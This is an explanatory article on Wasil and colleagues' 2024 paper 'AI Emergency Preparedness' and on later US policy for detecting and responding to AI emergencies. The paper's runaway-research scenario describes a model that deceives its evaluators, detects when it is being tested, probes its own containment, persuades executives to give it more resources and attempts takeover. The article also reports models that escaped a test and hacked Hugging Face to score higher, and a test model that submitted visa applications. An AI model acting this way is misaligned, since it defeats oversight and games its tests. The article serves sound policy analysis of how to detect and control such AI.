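# AI Emergency Preparedness: the 2024 paper by Wasil and co-authors on US government detection and response

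## The paper, its method and its three scenarios

AI emergency preparedness is a government's ability to predict, detect, prevent and respond to time-sensitive national security threats from artificial intelligence. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) examined how much of that ability the US federal government had. They imagined three emergencies, looked for points where officials would learn of each too late or fail to act, and recommended remedies.

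The paper has four authors: Akash Wasil of Georgetown University, Everett Smith, who worked independently, and Corin Katzke and Justin Bullock of the research group Convergence Analysis. Bullock was also at the University of Washington. Wasil came to the subject from psychology. TechCongress, a programme that places technologists in Congress, says in its profile *Akash Wasil* that he had been a doctoral student working on technology for mental health care and changed field after learning about trends in AI progress.

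The authors posted a first version on 3 July 2024 and a second on 27 July. In February 2025 they presented a version in Philadelphia at the AAAI conference, one of the main academic meetings on AI. That version omits the biological weapons scenario and keeps the other two. "AI Emergency Preparedness" describes the government's abilities as of mid-2024, when President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI was in force.

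Wasil and co-authors divide the government's task into three stages. In detection, officials receive information about a threat. In escalation, they recognise that it is serious and pass it to senior people who can act. In response, the government intervenes in time and effectively. Much of the information starts inside frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, and several of the proposed remedies aim to get it to officials. One is to have resident inspectors, government staff who work permanently at a site, as at US nuclear power plants. Other remedies concern what officials do next. These are emergency plans with triggers, or "red lines" (conditions fixed in advance that set a plan in motion), and tabletop exercises, in which officials talk through their decisions in an imagined crisis.

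### Preparing without a forecast

The approach comes from counter-terrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning, where officials have to prepare without knowing what form a threat will take or when it will arrive. Wasil had already developed the pandemic comparison in a June 2024 article for the Georgetown Security Studies Review. He drew four lessons from COVID-19 that apply whichever virus comes next: detect emergencies early, write a playbook of options beforehand, respond fast, and make the chain of command clear.

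To apply this to AI, Wasil and colleagues adapt scenario analysis, a planning technique in which people describe possible future events in some detail and ask how they would cope. In five steps, they name a threat, describe a plausible situation in which it arises, list how the government could find out about it, list how the government could respond to or prevent it, and look for gaps.

The second step is the most detailed. For each situation, the authors set a handful of variables: what the AI system can do, what its developer is like and what pressures it faces, how the public regards AI, how aware the government is of the danger, and how events unfold. They state that the results are illustrations, neither accurate in detail nor a full list of what could go wrong.

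The authors decide how much the officials in each scenario know, so a scenario in which officials overlook the danger is not evidence that real officials would overlook it. Evidence of real gaps has to come from elsewhere, mainly from the authors' reading of what the 2023 executive order did and did not require of companies. The authors also worked out the officials' responses themselves and did not present the scenarios to any officials. The scenarios can still show where a warning would have to go, and who would have to understand it, for the government to act in time.

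### Five assumptions, and the case for acting on them

The scenarios rest on five assumptions. Wasil and colleagues put each forward as something that could turn out to be true:

1. AI progress could accelerate rapidly once AI systems can do AI research. Better systems would do more of the work that produces still better systems, and the result would be what researchers call an intelligence explosion.
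2. AI systems could develop dangerous capabilities, and researchers may be unable to steer progress towards harmless ones only. Skill in planning or software engineering makes a model valuable, and the same skill makes it a threat if someone misuses it or nobody controls it.
3. The most powerful systems could be agents, with goals and an internal model of the world, that make some decisions on their own.
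4. Capabilities could grow faster than the techniques for understanding and controlling them.
5. Developers may be unable to control what goals these agents acquire, and the goals may differ substantially from the intended ones.

Wasil and co-authors decline to say how likely any of this is. They argue that a large share of leading AI researchers find the assumptions plausible, that national security risks follow if even some of them hold, and that a plausible threat to national security deserves preparation. What may be their best argument is in a footnote. Scientists may not agree about these risks until an emergency is dangerously close, so a government that waits for agreement would have to start planning during the crisis.

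There is now better evidence of what researchers think about the first assumption. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and a few other places in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies. The sample probably leans towards people with a prior interest in the question, since only 25 of the 182 people invited were interviewed, and ten of the 25 were found through recommendations and professional contacts. Still, the assumption only has to be plausible for the argument to work at this point, and the interviews support that much.

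Any one of the five assumptions creates some risk if it holds, but the first scenario, in which people lose control of an AI system through runaway research, requires nearly all of them to hold together. If, for illustration, each had a probability of 60% and they were independent, the probability of all five would be 0.6 to the fifth power, or about 8%. They are surely not independent (if control techniques lag badly, developers will also struggle to set an agent's goals), so the joint probability would be higher, though it could never exceed 60%. The biological weapons scenario requires only the assumption about dangerous capabilities, so someone who thinks the intelligence explosion is a fantasy can still want a plan for it.

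Many disasters are plausible, but no government can write, staff and rehearse a plan for every one. "AI Emergency Preparedness" does not rank the threats it describes. Its best answer to which threats deserve a plan comes from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which coordinates the US response to disasters and whose national risk assessment the paper takes as an inspiration. FEMA asks which realistic threats would be the hardest for the country to manage, what their impacts would be, and what capabilities the country would need to manage them. By that test, a threat deserves a plan if it would do great harm and officials could not improvise a response once it had begun. An AI emergency that unfolds within days meets the test, as does one that starts with a release nobody can undo.

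FEMA's question about capabilities also shortens the list of plans, because one capability can serve several threats. For example, "AI Emergency Preparedness" proposes interviews with company staff for both runaway research and the release of a dangerous model.

This reasoning works well for cheap, general measures. A drill or an up-to-date contact list is worth having even against a threat with a one-in-a-hundred chance of occurring. The reasoning works much less well for expensive measures such as nationalising AI development, which the paper also considers, because that decision would depend on probabilities the paper leaves open. AI Emergency Preparedness lists as strengths of preparedness that policymakers need not predict a threat's precise likelihood and that the government can invest in it without affecting innovation. Both claims are fair for drills, but neither is fair for a rule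 that stops a company from releasing its model.

### AI research that escapes control

The first scenario concerns loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. It begins at a leading AI company whose previous generation of models matched human experts on every software engineering benchmark that existed in 2024. Those models worked as assistants, proposing hypotheses and writing much of the code for experiments, and made the company's AI research two to three times faster. The company is now developing a new model that can make long-term plans and run experiments at superhuman speed. Preliminary estimates suggest that it makes research ten times faster.

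The company's leaders know about the idea of an intelligence explosion, but above all they want to stay ahead. Most employees expect to solve safety problems by trial and error, though a few are extremely worried. Some employees would make useful whistleblowers, but they do not know whom in government to contact or which concerns anyone there would take seriously. National security officials in Washington have also heard of intelligence explosions and do not dismiss the idea, but they give it a lower priority than China and the misuse of AI by hostile people.

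Tests then show that the model is close to being able to deceive the scientists who oversee it. It can recognize when it is being evaluated, which casts doubt on any later test. It finds new vulnerabilities in the software that contains it, and the safety team fears that it could soon copy itself to a data centre elsewhere. Most of the time it behaves like a helpful assistant, but the evaluators do not believe they could tell if it were lying.

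The model also suggests improvements to its own containment. These appear to work, but the scientists do not always understand why and cannot reliably check. The safety team asks for a slowdown or pause so that oversight can catch up. The leadership refuses, arguing that a less careful competitor would soon build an equally powerful system and that the company needs its model's help to solve the safety problems first.

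The company then loses control without a dramatic break-out. It runs thousands of experiments. People are no longer involved in some of the work, and in the rest they approve suggestions they have no time to examine or cannot understand. Within a few days to a few months, the system far surpasses the best human scientists, and its own earlier versions have designed most of the mechanisms meant to restrain it. Executives trust it because it keeps producing breakthroughs. It persuades them to deploy it more widely and give it more computing power, and once it has enough resources and influence, it attempts to take over.

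Wasil and colleagues sketch how a takeover might happen, with new weapons and engineered pandemics, and concede that this particular story "on its own seems quite unlikely". Their case depends little on it, because they argue that the time to intervene is before the intelligence explosion. A plan would therefore have to address the acceleration of research and the race between companies.

The scenario is weaker at an earlier step, from faster research to a system beyond human understanding. Ten times as many ideas do not produce ten times as much progress if each idea has to wait for an experiment on scarce computers. Field and colleagues note that critics such as the AI researcher François Chollet expect diminishing returns, or more basic constraints, to prevent a runaway. If they are right, the scenario would take years rather than days or months, and the government would have far more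 time. The same interviews give more support to the scenario's account of how people leave the process. Seventeen of the 25 researchers described a gradual path from coding help to autonomous research, and one professor expected companies to eventually "try to remove the humans" because humans would be the bottleneck. Seventeen also expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve the most capable research systems for internal use, in which case a government that watched only released products would miss the most important stage of development.

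### A foreign state steals the model

The second scenario tests whether a more responsible company would solve the problem. The model is the same, but its developer, again a US company, wants to stop for at least a few months to work on ways to contain it. If that work fails, the company plans to ask the government to prevent anyone from building models above a certain level of capability.

During the pause a foreign power steals the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy can run the model, so a thief benefits from the computing power, prepared data and refinements of method that went into it for a tiny fraction of the cost of training. The company had invested heavily in security, limited access to a moderate number of researchers and executives, run a programme against insider threats and occasionally paid outsiders to attack its systems. These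 measures would keep out many attackers but not a state, and the authors think it likely that an insider helped.

US intelligence had picked up signs that foreign states knew about the model and might be planning to steal it. But its dealings with the AI companies were mostly limited to workshops, roundtables and voluntary standards. People had begun to discuss closer partnerships, including government auditors inside the companies, but nobody had set one up.

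The foreign power now uses the stolen model to build more powerful ones, hoping to overtake the United States. If it lacks proper safeguards, it may lose control of them, as the company did in the first scenario. If it does find adequate safeguards, it can control an enormously powerful system and use it in cyber and physical attacks on other countries. This second outcome matters to the argument because it does not depend on AI systems acquiring goals of their own.

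Taken together, this scenario and the first mean that a frontier developer may lose control of its model if it hurries, but a rival may steal the model if it waits. "AI Emergency Preparedness" concludes that the government has to prepare before a theft, since nobody can recall the weights afterwards.

### A public release that nobody can undo

In the third scenario, a company decides to publish the weights of a powerful model, with no theft involved. Anyone can download the resulting open-weight model, so its release cannot be undone.

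Before the release, the company's tests show that the model has dangerous capabilities in biology. Engineers add safeguards to stop it from answering questions about biological weapons. Some of the company's scientists object that they cannot rule out someone later getting around the safeguards with cleverer prompts, additional software or further training. Others reply that the safeguards are robust and that an open model would do more to help people defend against disease than to help people spread it. The executives, who think most talk of AI danger is overblown and believe strongly in open technology, side with the second group. They also trust existing checks on the purchase of dangerous biological materials to catch anyone the safeguards miss.

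Within a few months, someone discovers a cheap way around the safeguards. The model now reduces the expertise and resources a person needs to make a biological weapon. It also makes existing checks on purchases less effective and could help make the weapons more lethal.

The government's knowledge is quite different in this scenario. The US AI Safety Institute, the federal body that tested advanced models at the time, has about 20 scientists working on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats from AI, and they work closely with about 50 at its British counterpart. Senior officials have had several briefings and widely accept that the threat is plausible, but they have little idea what the government should do about it. Better detection alone would not help them much, because they lack a plan and enough power to intervene before the release.

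The scenario includes a disagreement over two empirical questions: whether an open model would help defenders more than attackers, and whether existing checks would stop a person who had a model's help. The authors assume that the optimists are wrong on both. That is legitimate in a preparedness exercise, but it means that the scenario cannot serve as an argument against open-weight models in general. It supports the narrower point that the government has no second chance with a sufficiently capable model if the optimists are wrong about it.

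Wasil and colleagues add five shorter scenarios. In one, an AI system automates military research and does five to ten years of it in a single year. In another, an AI system automates nearly all the work of an intelligence agency. In two others, great powers come into conflict, either because AI threatens to undermine nuclear deterrence or because they compete for computing power and other resources, with Taiwan's chip industry an obvious flashpoint. In the last, the leaders of an AI company use a system they fully control to overpower the US government.

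### How much of the first scenario already holds

Part of the first scenario now describes real models. Its evaluators feared a model that could identify when they were testing it, and current models do sometimes say they suspect they are in a test. Such a model cannot necessarily tell tests from real use, but its good behaviour when it suspects a test is weaker evidence that it will behave well when it does not. The wish to hand research over to AI is also real. Field and colleagues report that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has named automating scientific discovery as one of the company's main priorities, with a plan to build automated researchers that improve AI further. The acceleration itself is harder to establish. Tests such as PaperBench and RE-Bench measure how well AI systems do machine learning research, but a score on set tasks covers only one part of how fast a company's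 research moves. In the 2025 interviews, four of the researchers proposed tracking the length of tasks a system can finish on its own. They described a path from software tasks of one or two hours, which systems could handle at the time, to research projects of forty hours or more. Whether research as a whole would speed up to match depends on how much of the work still has to wait for computers and human decisions. Critics of the intelligence explosion base their case on the same question.

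## How the government would learn of a threat and pass the warning up

A researcher at a frontier developer might see an unfinished model do something nobody expected partway through a training run, outside any formal test. For example, she might ask it to tidy up an experiment and find that it has designed a better one than her team could have. Her observation is useful only if it reaches a government official and then somebody who can act on it.

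### Where the warning stopped in 2024

In mid-2024 the relevant rules came from President Biden's executive order of October 2023. They applied to companies developing "dual-use foundation models", which the order defined as large general-purpose models that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security. Its examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carrying out powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. These companies had to tell the government that they planned to develop such a model, how they were protecting the work against intruders, who held the weights, and what they had found in red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Anyone with a large computing cluster also had to report where it was.

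The researcher's discovery falls outside all of this. Wasil and colleagues point out that companies had to report the results of safety tests, so nobody had a duty to tell anyone about something an employee noticed during ordinary work. The order did not require companies to run safety tests either, so a company that tested less had less to report. A company that did report could have continued training while officials read its report.

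Even if a warning reaches a junior official in some department, he may not know whom to tell. If he does reach a senior official, that person may not see the threat. A model that gives instructions for making a pathogen would alarm anyone, but one that makes its developer's research ten times faster sounds like good news for American industry to an official who doesn't know the argument about runaway research. An official who does recognize the threat may still not know which agency should handle it. The paper presents this as a plausible account of how things stood, but it cites no actual warning that was lost this way, so this part of its case is reasoning about an untested system.

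President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, within seven months of the paper's publication. This ended the reporting rules in which the paper had found gaps. A follow-up order, reproduced on the customs-law site CustomsMobile, told his advisers to immediately review everything agencies had done under the revoked order.

Trump's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, restored part of the earlier system in voluntary form. The National Security Agency (NSA) will use a secret benchmark to decide which new models count as frontier models. Participating developers can ask whether a model in development is likely to qualify, as heise reported in *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*. According to Eastern Mirror's *Donald Trump signs AI order to boost cyber defence*, the order explicitly authorises no mandatory licensing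 or preclearance. The same article quotes Senator Mark Warner's complaint that the administration had to "redo something it hastily dismantled in its first year". Warner has a point, but the new framework would not help the researcher much more than the old rules did. Her company could report what she saw when it asked the NSA about its model, but it would not be required to.

### Asking the people who would know

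The simplest remedy in the paper is for a government agency to interview researchers at the top three to five developers, perhaps monthly. The interviewers would ask which capabilities are most impressive, which look most dangerous for national security, how much AI is speeding up the company's own research, and what its safety plans and safety culture are like. Auditors in nuclear security and aviation already interview staff in this way.

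A researcher in an interview only has to answer questions, so she does not have to decide first whether an observation is serious enough to report. Wasil and colleagues do not stress this advantage. An interviewer who comes back every month also learns what is normal at the company and is more likely to notice a change.

The weakness is that an interview may come too late. Suppose interviews take place every 30 days, and the researcher notices the capability at a random point in that cycle, with w days left to act. The chance of an interview in that time is w/30 for periods of up to 30 days, which gives 10% for 3 days and 47% for 14 days. An interview is certain if there are 30 days or more. The researcher must also be among the people interviewed, she must speak, and the interviewer must understand her. If she is interviewed, and speaking and understanding each have an even chance, the 47%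 drops to about 12%. Weekly interviews would raise the chance of an interview within a 3-day period to 43%, but would take more than four times as much of everybody's time. The paper's runaway-research scenario takes from a few days to a few months, so monthly interviews would suit the slow version and would probably miss the fast one.

An employee who knows of a threat may well not report it. The paper quotes a 2024 open letter in which former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies themselves. They added that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. These protections would give little help to an employee who reported a lawful but alarming training run.

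### A staffed hotline

A researcher can call a hotline on the day she notices something. Wasil and colleagues want at least one hotline whose staff can recognise an AI emergency and know where to send the report, along with legal provisions that protect or reward people who come forward. The government could set up a new hotline or add trained people to an existing service, such as the incident reporting platform of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) or the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center.

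A hotline would cost little, and it would help the government both learn of a threat and pass the warning up, because the person who answers would know whom to alert next. But it depends on callers knowing that the line exists and deciding that what they saw justifies a call. Most callers will be wrong, as they are on any tip line, and an operator outside the company cannot check which of them are right. A hotline would be much more useful if the government already had someone at the company who could check.

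### Inspectors who stay

Wasil and colleagues propose placing auditors inside companies whose systems have major national security implications. The auditors would have privileged access to security-relevant information, attend staff meetings regularly and be free to interview people as they go. They model this on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspector programme. Of all the remedies for detection, this one would most help a researcher who saw something worrying, since she could mention it informally to the inspector, who could ask to see it the same day.

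The nuclear comparison makes the idea look a little better than it is. A reactor has a settled design and written operating limits, so an inspector can compare what the plant is doing with what its licence allows. Nobody has written such limits for a half-trained model. An inspector at an AI company would have to rely on personal judgement, in a field where even the developers disagree about how to interpret what they see. An inspector who spent years at one company could also come to share its views. And every inspector is one more person from whom a foreign intelligence service might obtain secrets, which is a serious risk because the paper's own theft scenario probably involves an insider.

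The government would also have to find the inspectors. It launched the US Tech Force in December 2025 to bring in technical staff, and by June 2026 the programme had hired ten people, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Placing two inspectors at each of five developers would require all ten.

### Officials who would understand, and an office to call

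Better detection would be wasted if a senior official dismissed the warning. Wasil and colleagues therefore ask for more briefings, hearings and training. When discussing whom to train, they point out that people who can build AI models are not necessarily good at imagining how an enemy would use one, forecasting what the next model will do, or planning for emergencies. They also suggest adding AI to the National Preparedness System, the framework federal agencies use to assess and plan for disasters. That would bring AI to the attention of professional emergency planners.

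Briefing officials has limits as a remedy. In the paper's biological weapons scenario, officials are well briefed but helpless. The benefit of briefings also fades as officials change jobs.

An office lasts longer, and the paper's model for one is the White House Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy, created in 2023 after COVID-19. That office's tasks include detecting biological threats, ensuring that federal plans exist, coordinating the departments and keeping the president informed. An AI office would similarly forecast dangerous capabilities, talk regularly to developers, write plans and alert the president and the national security advisers in an emergency. It would also give the junior official who received the researcher's report one obvious place to call. Its staff would combine AI expertise with experience in defence, risk management and emergency planning.

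An AI office would have a harder time getting information than a pandemic office does. Hospitals, laboratories and health departments count cases of disease as part of their ordinary work, so a pandemic office has a steady supply of data. The evidence about an unreleased AI model is inside one company. Without interviews or inspectors, an AI office would have little to read except the public discussion of AI, which the paper also suggests monitoring. The office would also depend on political support. Congress provided for the pandemic office by law, which gives it some protection from being revoked by a new president, as the 2023 executive order was, but a president could still ignore its warnings.

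### What happened in July 2026

Two years after the paper appeared, a real incident tested whether a threat would be detected. OpenAI was measuring how well some of its models could exploit vulnerable software, in an environment it believed was isolated. The models escaped to the open internet, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and took information that helped them score higher on the test. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that the immediate damage was limited, but observers described the incident as the first real-world case of loss of control.

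The escape attempts began around 9 July, and the models had access to Hugging Face's servers between 11 and 13 July, according to The News International's *How did OpenAI miss its own agent going rogue?* (2026), which draws on Reuters reporting. OpenAI took more than a week to realise that its own agent was responsible. Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company says that AI-assisted monitoring picked up the attack and that it informed law enforcement. Booth reports that it went to the local police before it knew whose models had broken in. Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July, and OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July. Two days later the White House was monitoring the incident, according to Revell's *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment* (2026).

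So the victim reported the break-in to the authorities as a computer crime. It would have become a matter for national security officials if they had known that an American developer's models had escaped from a test. OpenAI was in the best position to tell them, but did not know this itself for more than a week.

This is a problem for every remedy that relies on what employees notice. In the terms of the illustration above, the warning window opened only after the damage. An inspector would have done little better unless he had asked how closely the company watched its tests. But there had been signs for weeks. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) dates the first probing of the site, and the hijacking of some user accounts, to May. OpenAI has acknowledged that some early signs should have brought a faster response, according to International Business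 Times' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked Hugging Face In July* (2026). An OpenAI employee told Booth anonymously that models had broken out of such environments before, and that the company did not by default monitor the system on which it evaluated them.

A government interviewer who had asked about containment in June might well have heard the same. This is probably the best evidence so far for interviews, but it suggests that they are better suited to finding a weakness that has existed for months than to catching an emergency that has just begun. The calendar arithmetic was based on the second use.

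No law required OpenAI to disclose any of this. California and New York require large AI companies to report critical safety incidents, but Booth explains that this covers only incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy property worth over $1 billion. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's law, said that the version the legislature passed would have covered the July incident and that lobbying had weakened it before the governor signed it. In September, Senator Ed Markey responded to the wider problem with a bill to create a federal board that would investigate AI-driven cyberattacks and failures of oversight at AI companies (CyberScoop, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*, 2026). The board could find out why a warning had failed, but only afterwards.

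### The Super Intelligence Force

In October 2026 the administration set up a task force closer to the office the paper had proposed. Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force" in a social media post on 4 October, five days after his order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). ("Super intelligence", or SI, is now the administration's name for AI in general.) Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) says the other members include Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026) adds Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

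This is a real improvement for escalation. The Force reports to the president and his chief of staff, so a warning that reaches Clayton is almost at the top. It is less like the pandemic office in other ways. Its leaders all have other jobs, and its stated purpose, to keep America in the lead and protect the interests of all Americans, is much broader than preparing for emergencies. It also has a deadline. The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, and has 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to answer how the government should handle AI. It has asked the president's science advisers to report on "model control and accountability", as well as on biosecurity, dual-use AI, and the security of computer systems and essential infrastructure.

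The Force has also told companies to report incidents. In the week of its first meeting, its leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". Its first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Michael will build a system for companies to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) and other issues.

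None of this appears to be legally binding. The Force's work builds on a voluntary accord that AI executives signed at the White House in September, though Trump has called it "morally binding". According to a White House account relayed by Stan, officials discussed no new laws or rules at the first meeting. A company that kept quiet would still be taking a risk, since the head of the Federal Trade Commission is one of the people who issued the warning. But this kind of pressure works better for incidents that will become public anyway than for those only the company knows about.

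It is also unclear whether the system would pass on the researcher's warning. Breaches, hacks and jailbreaks are incidents that have already happened, but she has seen an unexpected ability in a model that has so far done no harm. Unless "other issues" includes such abilities, her observation could stop where it did in 2024. The rest of the arrangements are unfinished too. The National Institute of Standards and Technology held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026 with more than 400 participants. Its summary, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), still lists sharing information about incidents and deciding how responsibility is divided among developers, deployers and users as future work.

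Only Congress could give the government a legal right to place staff inside the companies. Government staff who only ran tests could miss what the researcher saw, but they would probably hear about it if they also sat in meetings and talked to employees. Congress could also make developers liable for harm that their models do to outsiders, which would give companies a financial reason to look for problems early.

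## How the government would respond, and what it must prevent beforehand

Suppose the researcher's warning gets through, and by the next morning the president's national security advisers accept that a company's model is dangerously speeding up AI research. Wasil and colleagues recommend that in the first 48 hours the federal government halt development of the system, secure its weights, and bring together AI and national security experts.

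In the paper's runaway-research scenario, even a two-day delay matters. If the model makes research ten times faster, 48 hours of deliberation would allow about 20 days' worth of normal progress, and two weeks would allow more than four months' worth.

### The first 48 hours as a checklist

Before anyone can act on these steps, someone must decide who gives each order, who must obey it, which law makes it binding, and what the person giving it needs to know. "AI Emergency Preparedness" answers few of these questions.

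| Step | Who gives the order, and to whom | Legal power | Information an official would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt development | The federal government, to the developer; no agency or official specified | Not stated | What counts as a warning sign; where the model is running |
| Secure the weights | The same | Not stated | Where every copy is, and who has access |
| Convene experts | The federal government; no host or guest list | None needed for an invitation | Names, telephone numbers and security clearances |

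The authors know that their list is incomplete. In their conclusion, they leave it to future work to identify what information the government would need, such as the locations of major data centres, and what it would need to be able to do, such as shut down a data centre quickly. They add that the government may need both the information and the abilities before an emergency. The duty to report the location of large computing clusters ended when the 2023 executive order was revoked, so an official might now have to ask a company where its model is running.

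It is hard to find an existing law that clearly authorises a halt order. The 2023 order based its reporting rules on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for directing industry towards national defence, but requiring a report is much less intrusive than stopping a company's work. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which presidents use for sanctions, covers threats that come wholly or substantially from abroad, so it would suit a theft by a foreign state better than a runaway project in California. A president could also telephone the chief executive and ask for a halt, and many companies would probably comply at first. But a company that disagreed could go to court, and the dispute could use up the 48 hours.

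The halt needs a clearer definition. Stopping a training run leaves the existing model in use, and in the runaway scenario the danger comes from a model that the company already uses to run experiments. The order would therefore also have to cover internal use. It would have to cover rivals too, since an order to only one company would help a less careful competitor catch up.

The meeting of experts comes last in the paper's list, but the official who signs the halt would want the experts' opinion first. The solution is to agree beforehand what evidence is enough to justify a halt.

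### Who could order a halt

A bill in Congress would complete most of the first row. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face. According to Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI Systems* (2026), developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. The secretary of homeland security could order a slowdown or shutdown of a system capable of catastrophic harm, after consulting the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence. Lieu, the new chair of the House Democratic caucus, wants Congress to pass the bill in the session that follows the November elections, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch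 Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026).

The bill would specify who gives the order and under what authority, but the secretary would still need to know that the system can cause catastrophic harm. That would be easy to argue after a cyberattack and much harder in the runaway scenario, where the model has so far mostly done excellent research.

Other bills would let a new regulator in the Commerce Department block dangerous models. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes two, Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, neither of which is law. Schiff's bill would also require approval before an advanced model's release. This requirement would fit the paper's biological weapons scenario well, because there the release is the emergency, but it would come too late for runaway research, which can happen without the company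 releasing anything.

So far a company, not the government, has done the halting. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes how OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI now has a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. This removes one practical obstacle at one company, since a government order to OpenAI would take far longer to agree on than to carry out. But the people who control the system are those who would lose most from a halt. In the 2024 paper's runaway scenario, the company's leadership would have such a system and decide not to use it.

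### A plan that officials could use

Wasil and colleagues want formal plans for specific scenarios. Each plan would include triggers, a flowchart of what to do, contact details for people at AI companies, computing providers and national security agencies, and concrete guidance on the most important actions. They offer the Department of Transportation's *Emergency Response Guidebook* as an example. A firefighter who knows no chemistry can look up the four-digit number on the side of an overturned tanker and learn how far to keep people away.

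A trigger has to link something an official can observe to a page of instructions. The paper gives no worked example, but its runaway scenario suggests one. In that scenario, the previous model made research two to three times faster, and the new one makes it ten times faster. A plan could require a call to the White House when a company's own estimate of the speed-up passes three times, and a halt on new experiments when it passes five. These figures are illustrative, and any such trigger would work only if companies measured the speed-up in the same way.

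The trigger for an action can be lower when the action costs less. A halt is worthwhile when the chance that the alarm is real exceeds the cost of the halt divided by the harm it would avert. If a two-day halt costs $100 million and would avert $50 billion of harm in a real emergency, it is worthwhile at any probability above 0.2%. Nationalising a company would cost far more, so it would need much stronger evidence. With a low trigger, though, a company that expects its own report to bring a halt has a reason to report late, so the trigger should also depend on something an inspector or outside tester can check.

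A plan must also assign each agency its role. The paper's model for this is a 2015 memorandum between the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Department of Homeland Security, FEMA's parent department, on their roles in a radiological emergency. An AI emergency could involve Homeland Security, Commerce, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies within hours, and each could reasonably assume that another was in charge.

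As a first step, the authors propose adding AI to the National Preparedness System, which uses 32 "core capabilities" to serve five aims: prevention, protection, mitigation, response and recovery. The system includes FEMA's national threat assessment, which sets targets for these capabilities, and officials compare the targets with what the country can already do. The authors note that FEMA's National Preparedness Report did not include AI risks.

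"AI Emergency Preparedness" makes two mistakes in summarizing the system, though neither affects its argument. It gives the number of components as six but lists only five, leaving out planning to deliver capabilities. It also lists equipment, training and exercises as core capabilities, although FEMA uses them as categories for describing gaps in any capability.

Including AI in the system would require someone to set a target, such as being able to confirm within six hours of an order that no copy of a given model is still running in its developer's data centres. Trying to meet that target would quickly show officials what they did not know. The system would help less with stopping the model, because much of it covers what communities do after a disaster, such as sheltering people and restoring power.

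The administration's AI Action Plan also addresses the consequences of a failure. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) quotes its call to add AI to existing incident-response doctrine so that failing systems do as little damage as possible to critical services and infrastructure. *CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in November 2026 CISA told its staff what senior officials need to know about major risks and the agency's ability to respond. That should help with an AI emergency that first looks like a cyberattack.

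The closest match to the paper's proposal is a document for companies, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from NIST, NSA and CISA. Under its ten voluntary practices, developers should write down how they would respond to defined scenarios, build ways to stop an AI agent quickly, set criteria for incident severity, run drills, and notify the government of incidents. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports that the agencies also want executives to hear the risks and then be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project.

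These practices would have helped in July 2026, but they fit the paper's scenarios poorly. NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls. They exclude actions directed by an adversary, so the definition would not cover a foreign state running a stolen model or a terrorist getting around a model's safeguards. It also would not cover a model that made research ten times faster on its developer's instructions.

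### What RAND's exercises found

*AI Emergency Preparedness* recommends regular drills to check that a plan works. RAND, a non-profit research organisation, has come closest to holding them. Its Day After AGI exercises concern crises on the way to artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, and RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now puts the total in the hundreds.

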